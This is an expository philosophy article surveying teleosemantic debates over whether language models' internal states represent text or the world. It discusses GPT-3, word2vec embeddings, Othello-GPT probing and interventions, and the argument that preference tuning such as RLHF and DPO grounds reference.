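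Butlin holds that only proper functions fix content. When we explain behaviour by what a state represents, we refer to a disposition that earlier selection shaped, and later uses did not shape it. On this view, asking GPT-3 about kings gave it an expedient function concerning history but did not change the contents of its states. Philosophers who think that deployment itself can supply functions disagree.

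Butlin's argument faces a difficulty because the definition of a proper function refers to what the makers intended. OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on trivia and many other tasks, so they presumably wanted more from it than probable text. If that aim guided their work, answering questions correctly may have been one of GPT-3's proper functions. Butlin could reply that whatever the researchers hoped for, the training program raised the probability of the next word in the text, whether or not the text was true. This seems right, but it makes the argument depend on the training history instead of anyone's intentions. Most teleosemanticists would welcome the change, since they already avoid appealing to designers' intentions.

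### The triage chatbot

Butlin denies that GPT-3, whose only contact with the world was through text, represented skin, but he thinks another system limited to text could. His example is a hypothetical chatbot for medical triage. Its function is to question a patient, arrive at a likely diagnosis and recommend what to do, and it might even alert the emergency services. By far the most likely way for it to perform this function is to keep a record of the patient's symptoms and history during the conversation. If the record is accurate, the diagnosis will probably be right. The chatbot therefore has states with contents such as "there is a red patch of skin on the user's calf".

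Suppose a patient types "calf" by mistake when the rash is on the shin. The chatbot's record is false, because its function is to represent the patient's leg. If GPT-3 had received the same message, its corresponding state would have been accurate, because the word "calf" was in the input.

For a system to have the concept of skin, Butlin requires that it both represent skin and be able to recombine what it represents. If it can represent that skin is red and a plant is green, it must also be able to represent that skin is green and the plant is red. He thinks a good triage chatbot would probably meet the recombination requirement, because patients report symptoms in unusual combinations. He adds that it could share our concepts by using our words, even though it has never felt a headache.

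### What word2vec learns

Butlin infers the contents of GPT-3's states from its function without examining any particular state. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory examines the states of a simpler system, word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Word2vec is a method for producing word embeddings, the vectors (lists of numbers) that a network uses for words. In an earlier lecture on the project, at Umeå University in 2023, Mallory described word2vec as relatively straightforward, since it has no attention mechanism, unlike later language models, and no further stage of training.

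Word2vec has two main versions. One predicts a word from the words around it, while the other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word. Both learn only from which words occur near each other. Skip-gram is easier to analyse. It has two vectors for each word, an embedding for the word itself and a context vector for its role as a neighbour of other words.

In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues introduced an efficient way to train skip-gram, called negative sampling. The training program collects real pairs from the text, each consisting of a word and one of its neighbours. For every real pair, it also makes k fake pairs by combining the same word with neighbours drawn at random. The network then has to distinguish real pairs from fake ones. It multiplies each number in the word's embedding w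 by the matching number in the context vector c, adds up the results to get w · c, and gives the pair the following probability of being real:

σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c))

For each real pair, training tries to maximise

log σ(w · c) + Σ log σ(−w · c′),

where the sum covers the k fake neighbours c′. The first term rewards the network for accepting the real pair, and the second for rejecting the fakes. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, show why the fakes are necessary. Without them, the network could get an almost perfect score by making all its vectors the same and accepting every pair.

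The same two researchers later worked out what successful training produces. If the vectors contain enough numbers, then according to Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, the best possible values satisfy

w · c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log k.

The fraction compares how often the two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Apart from the constant k, the formula contains only frequencies of words in the text.

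### Three words and their contexts

Suppose a small text about fruit contains 100 real pairs for each of the words "ripe", "unripe" and "mouldy", counting only pairs whose neighbour is "eat" or "bin". Overall, "eat" and "bin" are equally common as neighbours. The program makes one fake pair for each real one, so k = 1, and draws the fake neighbours in proportion to their frequency. (Mikolov and colleagues adjusted these proportions slightly.) Each word will then have about 50 fake pairs with "eat" and 50 with "bin".

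"Ripe" occurs with "eat" in 80 real pairs and 50 fake ones. The best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is therefore 80/130, and the network gives this estimate when w · c = log(80/50) ≈ 0.47. For simplicity, let the context vectors be (1, 0) for "eat" and (0, 1) for "bin". The first number in each word's embedding is then its dot product with "eat", and the second is its dot product with "bin".

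| Word | Real pairs with "eat" | Real pairs with "bin" | Best embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ripe | 80 | 20 | (0.47, −0.92) |
| unripe | 60 | 40 | (0.18, −0.22) |
| mouldy | 10 | 90 | (−1.61, 0.59) |

On Millikan's theory, a representation has a producer that makes it and a consumer that uses it. In skip-gram, the natural candidate for the producer is the training procedure, which shapes each embedding in response to the text. The natural consumer is the part of the network that combines the embedding with context vectors to calculate probabilities. This consumer can do its job well only if the words occur together as often as the embedding leads it to predict. The embedding for "mouldy" therefore represents that the word occurs near "eat" a fifth as often as expected by chance, and near "bin" 1.8 times as often. This fits Mallory's claim that the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts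 about the contexts in which words appear.

The numbers in an embedding have content only in relation to their consumer. If we doubled every embedding and halved every context vector, their products would stay the same, and so would the network's predictions. The embedding for "ripe" would begin with 0.94 instead of 0.47, but it would still represent the same facts about the text.

An embedding can also be wrong. If training stopped early and left "mouldy" with 0.3 as its first number, the network would treat "eat" as a more likely neighbour of "mouldy" than it would be by chance, which is false of this text. Real systems contain many such errors. Levy and Goldberg's experiments used a vocabulary of 189,533 terms and vectors of at most 1,000 numbers, so the vectors could not match every frequency. Training allows larger errors for rare pairs, because those errors add less to the training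 loss.

An embedding's accuracy does not depend on facts about fruit. Suppose someone adds hundreds of copies of the warning "Do not eat mouldy fruit" to the text. The word "mouldy" now occurs near "eat" much more often, so its correct embedding moves closer to that of "ripe", even though mouldy fruit is no better to eat than before.

### At once descriptive and directive

Mallory calls embeddings pushmi-pullyu representations. The term comes from Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) and refers to a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Millikan begins with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. An inventory of what someone has bought is a descriptive representation, so if it does not match the bag, the list is wrong. A shopping list is a directive representation, so if it does not match, the mistake is in the bag.

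Some representations are both descriptive and directive. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to it. Bringing them is the call's function, so it has the directive content "come here and eat". But coming benefits the chicks only if there is food, so the call also has the descriptive content "there is food here". Millikan stresses that this is simpler than having two separate representations. A chick doesn't need to form a belief about where the food is, combine it with a desire to eat and infer what to do, because the call leads directly to action.

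An embedding works in a similar way. The network calculates the probability that "bin" occurs near "mouldy" directly from the embedding. It does not first represent that the words occur near each other, then represent the goal of predicting well, and then infer a prediction from the two. The descriptive content is that "bin" is a common neighbour of "mouldy", and the directive content is, roughly, "give 'bin' a high probability".

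Calling embeddings pushmi-pullyu is informative only if some representations are not pushmi-pullyu. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan's kind of theory rules out such exceptions. On this kind of theory, a state is a representation only if it has a consumer whose job is to produce some effect, and whose success depends on some condition. The condition gives the state descriptive content. The state is also supposed to make the consumer produce the effect, which gives it directive content. Every possible representation therefore has both kinds of content. This is a problem for teleosemanticists, who want to say that some beliefs are purely descriptive and some desires purely directive. Pushmi-pullyu representations were introduced partly to explain how these purer states could have developed from simpler ones.

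The usual reply is that a belief is not tied to any particular action. Believing that there is an umbrella in the closet can help someone keep dry, but it can also help them work out whether a friend has returned it. Artiga answers that the theory still needs a definite set of effects to fix the descriptive content. Beavers slap the water with their tails when danger is near. If other beavers responded in many ways, some hiding, some fleeing and some guarding the burrow, the slap would still mean "danger", because danger is what makes all these responses useful. But the slap would also be supposed to bring about one of these responses, so it would have directive content too, though less specific. Millikan has since replied that Artiga misunderstands her position.

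The dispute matters less for embeddings than for beliefs. During training, a skip-gram embedding has only one use, so it counts as pushmi-pullyu even if the term covers only states tied to a particular kind of response. If Artiga is right, calling embeddings pushmi-pullyu adds nothing to the claim that they are representations with consumers, but this doesn't affect the claim that their descriptive contents are about words and contexts.

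### Embeddings as icons

Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation. A representation is iconic in Millikan's sense if certain changes to it correspond systematically to changes in what it represents. For instance, if a honeybee turned her dance, it would represent nectar in a correspondingly different direction.

The three embeddings above have this property. To get from "ripe" to "unripe", we subtract 0.29 from the first number and add 0.69 to the second. Since e^(−0.29) ≈ 0.75 and e^0.69 ≈ 2, the change corresponds to occurring three quarters as often near "eat" and twice as often near "bin". Adding 0.69 to the second number of any embedding would double the frequency near "bin" it represents.

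This also helps to explain a well-known feature of word embeddings. Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the embedding for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a result closer to "Paris" than to any other word. This arithmetic works if the words that appear around "Madrid" differ from those around "Spain" in the same way that the words around "Paris" differ from those around "France". Patterns in text could therefore explain the result, even though the network seems to have learned what a capital city is without being given any information about capitals, which might suggest that its embeddings are about more than text.

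Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, show mathematically how such patterns can arise. In their model, each word has attributes, such as royal or not royal and feminine or masculine, and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. Embeddings built from the logarithms of the resulting frequencies then satisfy king − man + woman = queen exactly. The model also explains why the pattern survives in real embeddings when researchers remove the pairings of "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman" from the data, since all the other neighbours of these words still carry it.

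Mallory distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, which leaves room to ask separately what a feature shared by the embeddings of royal words represents. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, being royal affects a word's embedding only by changing which words occur nearby. If the shared feature represents anything in that model, the teleosemantic candidate for its content is the property of having the kind of neighbours that royal words have, rather than royalty, even though "royal" sounds like a fact about people.

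It is less clear that being iconic helps give embeddings their content. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea asks whether correspondences of this kind help explain anything in Millikan's theory. He later required that a system's own processing be sensitive to a relation for that relation to represent anything, which strengthens the doubt for word2vec. Skip-gram combines one embedding at a time with context vectors, and never compares the embedding for "Madrid" with the one for "Paris". Researchers subtract one from the other after training. By Shea's standard, the relation between the two embeddings therefore represents nothing within skip-gram, like the relation between two bee dances.

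### What further training could change

Butlin and Mallory both accept that text-trained networks have representations with real contents, but they think those contents are about language. On their view, the network's states can also carry a great deal of information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. People could learn about skin diseases from GPT-3's output even if none of its states represented a disease.

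The view's implications for models with further training depend on what that training rewards. Butlin's definition of a proper function covers the modification of an artefact as well as its production, so later training can add functions that pre-training did not supply. If a company continued to train GPT-3 on medical textbooks by the same method, the model's function would still be to predict text. If the company instead adjusted the weights according to whether the model's diagnoses proved correct, the model would acquire a function concerning patients. Instructing GPT-3 to act as a doctor would not change its weights, so on Butlin's account it would gain only an expedient function.

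Even when further training supplies a new function, it may be unclear which states acquire new contents. Levy and Goldberg note that engineers usually keep word2vec's embeddings after training and discard the context vectors, so the original consumer no longer exists. On a selected-effect account, the embeddings keep their old contents, much as a damaged heart keeps its function. Suppose an engineer then feeds the embeddings into a new network and trains that network to tell whether customers liked a product. The embedding for "mouldy" has not changed, but it now has a consumer whose success depends on what customers thought of their fruit. The new network's output may well represent the customers' opinions. It is less clear whether the embedding now does so too, or is still only about the neighbours of the word "mouldy" in the text that shaped it.

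## The view that predicting text can select for states about the world

Butlin and Mallory both hold that a network trained only to predict text has contents only about text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue instead that pre-training can sometimes give a language model's states referential grounding, which is a connection to the things in the world that the states are about.

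They find it easy to show that a model's states can carry information about the world at second hand, since people wrote the training text and the world shaped what they wrote. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others have told them about it. But to have content, the states must also have the function of carrying that information, and it is harder to show that pre-training can give them this function.

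### Tracking the world as a means of prediction

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and success at it depends only on the text. The ultimate functions are broader goals that the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing things accurately, and success at these can depend on how the world is. The word "ultimate" may mislead, because the training program scores only the predicted token. If a state tracks the world during pre-training, it does so as a means of predicting text.

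A means to an end can have its own function. The function of heart valves is to stop blood from flowing backwards, though this matters only because it helps the heart to pump. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply the same idea to language models. They say that some internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook, so training for prediction could select for the ability to track features of the world.

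Tracking the world can work better than memorising text because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. In a board game, for instance, players can reach the same position by many different orders of moves, and the same moves are legal afterwards whichever order they used. A network that memorised transcripts would need a separate entry for each order, while one that kept track of the position could treat them all alike.

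The link between prediction and compression makes this more precise. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store that token. Storing a whole text x₁, x₂, … therefore takes

L = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) bits.

Apart from a constant factor, pre-training reduces the number of bits needed to store the text using the model's predictions, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Suppose 40 squares of a board are empty but only 8 of them are legal moves, all equally likely. Storing the next move takes log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits with a model that identifies only the empty squares, but log₂ 8 = 3 bits with one that identifies the legal moves.

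This equivalence holds for every predictor, including one that memorises, so it does not by itself favour states about the world. The formula leaves out the size of the network. A large enough network could store its training text and score extremely well on it, so the pressure against memorising must come from limited capacity or a constant supply of new text. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that when data come from a structured domain, the most efficient compression follows the causes that produced the data. This is plausible for a game, in which a few rules generate every transcript. Ordinary text has few such rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to produce states about the world only in limited domains.

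### Othello-GPT

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on moves from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues built it for *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to find out whether a network that predicts sequences memorises surface patterns or develops a model of the process that produces them.

Othello is a game for two players on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black and White take turns to place a disc so that it traps a line of enemy discs between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A move that traps nothing is illegal. A transcript lists the squares played, such as F5 D6 C3, and does not show the board, the colours or which discs changed.

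Li and colleagues used one token for each of the 60 squares on which a player can move. They trained one version of the model on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games in which a program had chosen legal moves at random. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on the random games and 5.17% after training on the championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

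Researchers tested whether Othello-GPT had memorised its training games by removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and training a new version on the rest. The new version's error rate on the full range of games was only 0.02%. Some positions from the missing games could also arise in the remaining games through a different order of moves, but the model receives only moves, not positions. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes this result as strong evidence that Othello-GPT is not a look-up table, since such a table would have had no entries for the missing games.

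The researchers next trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, had an error rate of at least 20% in classifying squares as black, white or empty. A slightly more complex kind of probe had an error rate of only 1.7% on the trained model, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

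Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the first probes had been trained on the wrong categories. The model codes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. To recover a disc's colour, a probe has to combine this code with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from 75% to as much as 99.6%.

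Both teams also intervened on the activations to see whether the model used this information. For example, if three neighbouring squares in a row are "mine", "yours" and "empty", the player can move on the empty square because this traps the middle disc. If a researcher changes the activations so that the middle square is coded as "mine", the move no longer traps anything in that row. The model should then stop predicting the move, unless it traps a disc in another direction.

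Li and colleagues made such changes by repeatedly adjusting the activations until the probe's output matched the new board. Nanda and colleagues added a vector in the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction. Both teams then took the model's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves they left out.

| Intervention | Average errors without it | Average errors with it |
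|---|---|---|
| Changing one square (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Changing a disc's owner (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Interventions in the second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

No transcript leads to the impossible boards, so the model could not have memorised which moves to predict for them, yet its predictions followed the altered board almost perfectly.

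### How much of the model depends on the board

Later authors have mostly accepted that Othello-GPT tracks the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a compelling example of a model that updates an internal record as a situation changes. The paper compares the discovery to hearing someone out of sight call out legal moves in a game you are playing, then finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board.

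However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this becomes more common towards the end. If the model always worked out the board before the legal moves, the board should appear first. The result held when they checked only the squares that made each move legal. They suggest that the model has simpler methods for late positions, when most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move. But changing the board coding still changes the predictions at this stage (last row of the table), so the model seems to use these simpler methods alongside the board coding rather than instead of it.

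The interventions are better evidence than the probes alone. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. If so little processing is enough to make the board readable, a probe's success is weak evidence about how the model chooses moves.

Other sequence models may have less orderly states. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Vafa and colleagues (2024) devised new tests for games, navigation tasks and logic puzzles, and found that models that did well on existing tests differed in how coherent their internal models were. A model can therefore give mostly correct answers without a consistent record of the situation.

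### Harding's criteria

As Yetman explains, the philosopher Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for deciding when a component of a network represents something. A pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the pattern must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

The relevant kind of information is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an activation pattern R and a property Z,

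I(R; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z and H(Z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If a square is equally likely to be "mine", "yours" or "empty", the uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Activations that settled the matter would carry all 1.58 bits. The accuracy of the probes shows that Othello-GPT's activations come close to this for most squares, and the interventions show that the model uses the information.

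Othello-GPT also seems to meet the misrepresentation criterion. After an intervention, its activations match a board that differs from the one the moves have produced, and it predicts moves that would be legal on that other board. But this is an error about the board only if the activations are about the board. If they were about which tokens are likely to come next, the intervention would have made them wrong about that instead. Harding's criteria help to establish that a state represents something, but they don't settle which of several correlated contents it represents.

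The choice of task raises a similar problem. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task. A researcher could describe Othello-GPT as finding legal moves or as predicting tokens, and each description suggests a different standard of error. A teleosemantic theory is supposed to derive that standard from the model's history.

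Yetman objects to the criteria for other reasons. He thinks representation should not be relative to a particular task, since a map of Toronto can help someone make any journey in the city. He also drops the misrepresentation criterion, because accuracy and success don't always go together. A driver who keeps to the highways can succeed with a map that is wrong about everything else, and a driver with a perfect map will get lost if they hold it upside down. These examples show that accuracy alone does not explain success, but they don't show that a state could have content without being capable of error, since the map that is right only about the highways clearly misrepresents the rest of the city.

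### Is the board outside language?

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the accuracy of Othello-GPT's states depends on the actual state of the game and not merely on linguistic patterns. But a program generated the 20 million random games without a physical board, and each position followed from the moves and the rules. A sentence's grammatical structure follows from its words and the rules of grammar in much the same way, and that structure is part of language. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the rules of Othello as "essentially a kind of language" in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. Butlin allows that GPT-3 may represent grammatical properties, so he could accept that Othello-GPT represents the board without changing his view.

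People played the championship games, so the transcripts can contain recording errors. Suppose a player puts a disc on D3 and someone records it as D4. The later moves in the transcript will be legal in the real position but may not be legal in the position the transcript implies. A model that could detect such errors would predict the rest of the game better by tracking the real board. If training had favoured that ability, there would be a strong case that the model's states were about the board and not just about the transcript. The random games contain no such errors, and Nanda and colleagues studied the version of the model trained on those games.

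Othello-GPT is therefore better evidence that prediction can select for states about hidden structure than that it can select for states about the world. Kings and rashes are harder cases than Othello positions because no text logically settles the facts about them. For a state to be about a patient's rash, it must be possible for the state to be wrong even when it fits everything in the text.

### From using information to being selected for it

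How a trained model uses a state also does not establish why training kept it. Intervening on a finished network shows what a state contributes now, but this contribution could be a side effect, like the noise the heart makes.

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, require evidence that disabling a mechanism reduces a system's success, and separate evidence that the mechanism persisted because it improved that kind of success. They apply this to a simple artificial agent that follows commands such as "red west", which tells it to go to a point just west of a red landmark. The agent carried out seven of the eight possible commands, but none after the researchers disabled the part that took in the second word. Quigley and Maynard conclude that this part contributes to the agent's present success, but they class its history as "uncertified". Conversely,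 training may have kept a mechanism for some effect, but a backup can hide the result of removing it.

The Othello-GPT experiments also intervened on a finished model. Still, there is a reasonable case that the model's coding of the board persisted because it was useful. The accurate coding developed during training, which rewarded only predicting the next move, and the coding helps the model do that. More direct evidence would have to come from the training itself, for example from retraining the model with a different reward.

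Training would still have to have kept the coding because it carried information about the board, and Shea's theory supports this step. Which moves are legal depends directly on the position, and the program that generated the random games had to take the position into account to choose legal moves. The match between the coding and the position therefore explains the model's success without a further correlation, whereas a match with the facts about English kings explains GPT-3's success only through one.

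Goldstein and Levinstein argue more generally that language models can meet each of several conditions philosophers have placed on representation, including the teleosemantic one. On their account, training retains configurations of weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection retains traits that increase fitness. Other philosophers dispute this comparison, but even if it is sound, the function it most directly supports is reducing prediction error. To show that training selects for states about the world, Goldstein and Levinstein also need the claim that tracking the world is a means of predicting text, which could be true for some topics and false for others.

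In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a highly intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages without ever seeing the things they mention. One islander then describes a newly invented catapult. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is unclear whether the octopus can represent the catapult, partly because it is unclear whether any process of optimisation has led it to track catapults. The same doubt arises for a language model whenever it is unclear whether training has led it to track a particular thing.

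Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a case like that of the two fruit sorters. One language model goes through pre-training and preference tuning, while another goes through only pre-training but happens to end up with exactly the same weights. They say the second model has whatever contents pre-training can establish, but lacks any that the first gained from preference tuning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. According to Yetman, the right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers shuffled the pairs at random. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard success at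 this task as depending on facts about the world. They propose that the model optimises for the task as it processes the prompt, and that this selects activation patterns suited to the task.

One result makes this interpretation doubtful. Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole set of colours, so that each name went with the wrong code but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model then scored 36%. The prompt determined which answers counted as correct, and these were false of the actual colours, so the model's success cannot have depended on giving colours their real names. It seems to have relied on the relations between colours. It is also unclear whether a process within a single prompt can supply a selected-effect function, since the activation patterns do not last beyond that prompt.

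### Colours, places and capital cities

If a language model contains a pattern of relations that matches the relations among colours, the pattern may represent colours. Williams examines this proposal using a theory of structural correspondence like Shea's. He begins with Abdou and colleagues (2021), who compared three models' activations for colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The match was modest but statistically significant, so words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. In another study, Gurnee and Tegmark recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 models.

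Williams argues that such matches are not enough, since the match with colours may be a side effect of a match with words. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look, so a model that had learned only how people use the words would have activations that matched the colours too. He therefore adopts Shea's two requirements in addition to resemblance, that the model's processing be sensitive to the internal relations and that the match help explain the model's success.

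For the first requirement, he cites work by Merullo and colleagues on questions about capital cities. They extracted a vector that moved a model from "Poland" towards "Warsaw" and added it to the activations for other countries. With "China" the model moved towards "Beijing", and with "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the results suggest that some models use relations between vectors in their calculations.

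The second requirement depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard yet and still write "Warsaw". A model that also writes "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict text. Williams thinks models with only pre-training have the task of predicting text, because the truth of the text made no direct difference to their training.

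Predicting text could still select for states about the world. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, a model might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer to fit the writer. Or it might rely only on which names tend to occur together. Williams proposes an experiment to tell these methods apart, using cases where the facts and the word patterns diverge. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely, and see which change improves its text predictions more. If matching the real capitals helped more, the model would be using its correspondence with the world to predict text.

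In the closest experiment so far, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two models, then pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at saying which country a city was in. But neither model had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, so by Williams's standard the researchers should have measured how well the models predicted text, not whether their answers were true. They also didn't test what would happen if they disrupted the match with word patterns instead, so both explanations remain open.

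## The view that human feedback gives language models functions concerning the world

In preference tuning, unlike pre-training, people judge a language model's answers and may know whether those answers are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on this difference and treat their argument from pre-training as more tentative. They first circulated both arguments in April 2023 and published a revised version in February 2026.

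### From symbols to vectors

The problem they set out to solve comes from an earlier one about AI that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, carried out typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks. Winograd's code specified which simulated objects the word "block" applied to. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the meanings of such symbols could belong to the system itself, when they seemed "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the task to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up one unfamiliar word only leads to others.

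Language models compute with vectors, which training shapes so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. The symbols in a program like SHRDLU, by comparison, are arbitrary. But if only text has shaped the vectors, they still seem to connect words only to other words. The vector grounding problem is the question of whether the states and outputs of such a network can be about anything outside language, independently of the meaning people read into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière call a meaning "intrinsic" if it does not depend on an interpreter. If ants crawling over sand happen to trace the word "rain", the pattern has no intrinsic meaning.

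Researchers use the word "grounding" for several different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about, such as the word "Paris" to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of sensation and movement, such as the word "football" to a memory of kicking a ball.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, as when a child learns that bachelors are unmarried men.
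- Communicative grounding occurs when people in a conversation adjust to each other until they use their words for the same things.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of information, such as the rules about blood infections in MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s.

In their view, only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect representations to more representations. A memory of kicking a ball must itself be connected to balls. Two speakers can agree on what they are talking about only if their thoughts are already about something, and database entries need meanings too. They allow one exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in how we reason with them.

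### The argument from preference tuning

Their solution combines information and function, the two ingredients they take from teleosemantics. We can set it out in six steps.

1. An internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of carrying it.
2. People who interact with the world wrote the text that language models learn from, so the models' states carry information about the world indirectly.
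3. Preference tuning selects among a model's internal states according to how people judge the outputs these states help to produce.
4. When the judges favour factual accuracy, an output's success depends on how the world is, and not just on which words usually go together.
5. Some states therefore persist through tuning because the information they carry helps the model give accurate answers.
6. These states have the function of carrying that information, so they refer to things in the world.

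Coelho Mollo and Millière support the claim about indirect information by pointing out that even the order of words often reflects how things in the world are ordered or related. "I came, I saw, I conquered" lists three events in the order they happened, and words for closely related things tend to appear close together. They accept that a model gets all of this information through people, but reply that the problem is whether a state has a meaning of its own, not how it came to have one.

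The claims about selection depend on what preference tuning does to a network.

### How preference tuning works

Before preference tuning, a model usually goes through instruction tuning, in which it learns to imitate good responses to instructions. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the answer they preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model gives each answer a score r(x, y). Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the average of

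log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ is the same function as in word2vec. Here it turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge will prefer the first answer.

The next stage adjusts the language model itself. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) the same probability before preference tuning. Training now maximises the average, over answers the model produces, of

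r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The first term favours answers with high scores. The second keeps the model near its starting point, with a strength that depends on the positive number β. Without the second term, the model might drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the reward model, called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They start from the fact that the best possible π in the formula above is proportional to π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the score gives

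r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. It therefore cancels when we subtract one score from another. Putting the result into the reward model's formula gives a quantity that the language model can maximise directly:

log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]).

DPO thus makes preferred answers more likely, and rejected answers less likely, relative to each other and to where they started.

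### Judges who care only about accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate their argument with an imaginary model that has been through pre-training and instruction tuning. Judges rank its answers solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and DPO then adjusts the model to fit the rankings.

Suppose one of the prompts asks for the capital of Australia. Before preference tuning, the model answers "Sydney" with probability 0.8 and "Canberra" with probability 0.2. The judges choose "Canberra" in 80% of comparisons, because a few of them have the fact wrong. To match their choices, the quantity inside σ has to equal log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If β = 0.5, the model achieves this by swapping its two probabilities:

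0.5 × [log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8)] ≈ 0.5 × (1.39 + 1.39) = 1.39.

If β = 1, which holds the model closer to its starting point, it ends up giving each answer half the time.

None of these formulas mentions truth, which affects the training only through the judges. Still, it does affect it. Suppose Australia had moved its capital to Perth after the end of pre-training but before the judges started work. The pre-training text would still favour "Canberra" over "Perth", and a model that said "Canberra" would still predict that text well. Judges who had heard the news would reject the answer. What counts as success in tuning has changed with the facts, although the pre-training text has not. (This assumes that judges reward true answers and not merely pleasing ones, which is doubtful for real judges.)

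The claim that tuning selects states that track the facts needs further argument. From this one prompt, the model might learn only to say "Canberra" when someone asks about Australia. But suppose the judges compare answers to thousands of questions, and the model already has two states that are relevant to many of them. One state reflects what people commonly write, and the other reflects what careful sources write. Tuning would make the answers depend more on the second state. Shea's theory suggests that this state would represent the facts themselves rather than just what careful sources write, since agreement with careful sources explains success with the judges only because such sources are usually right.

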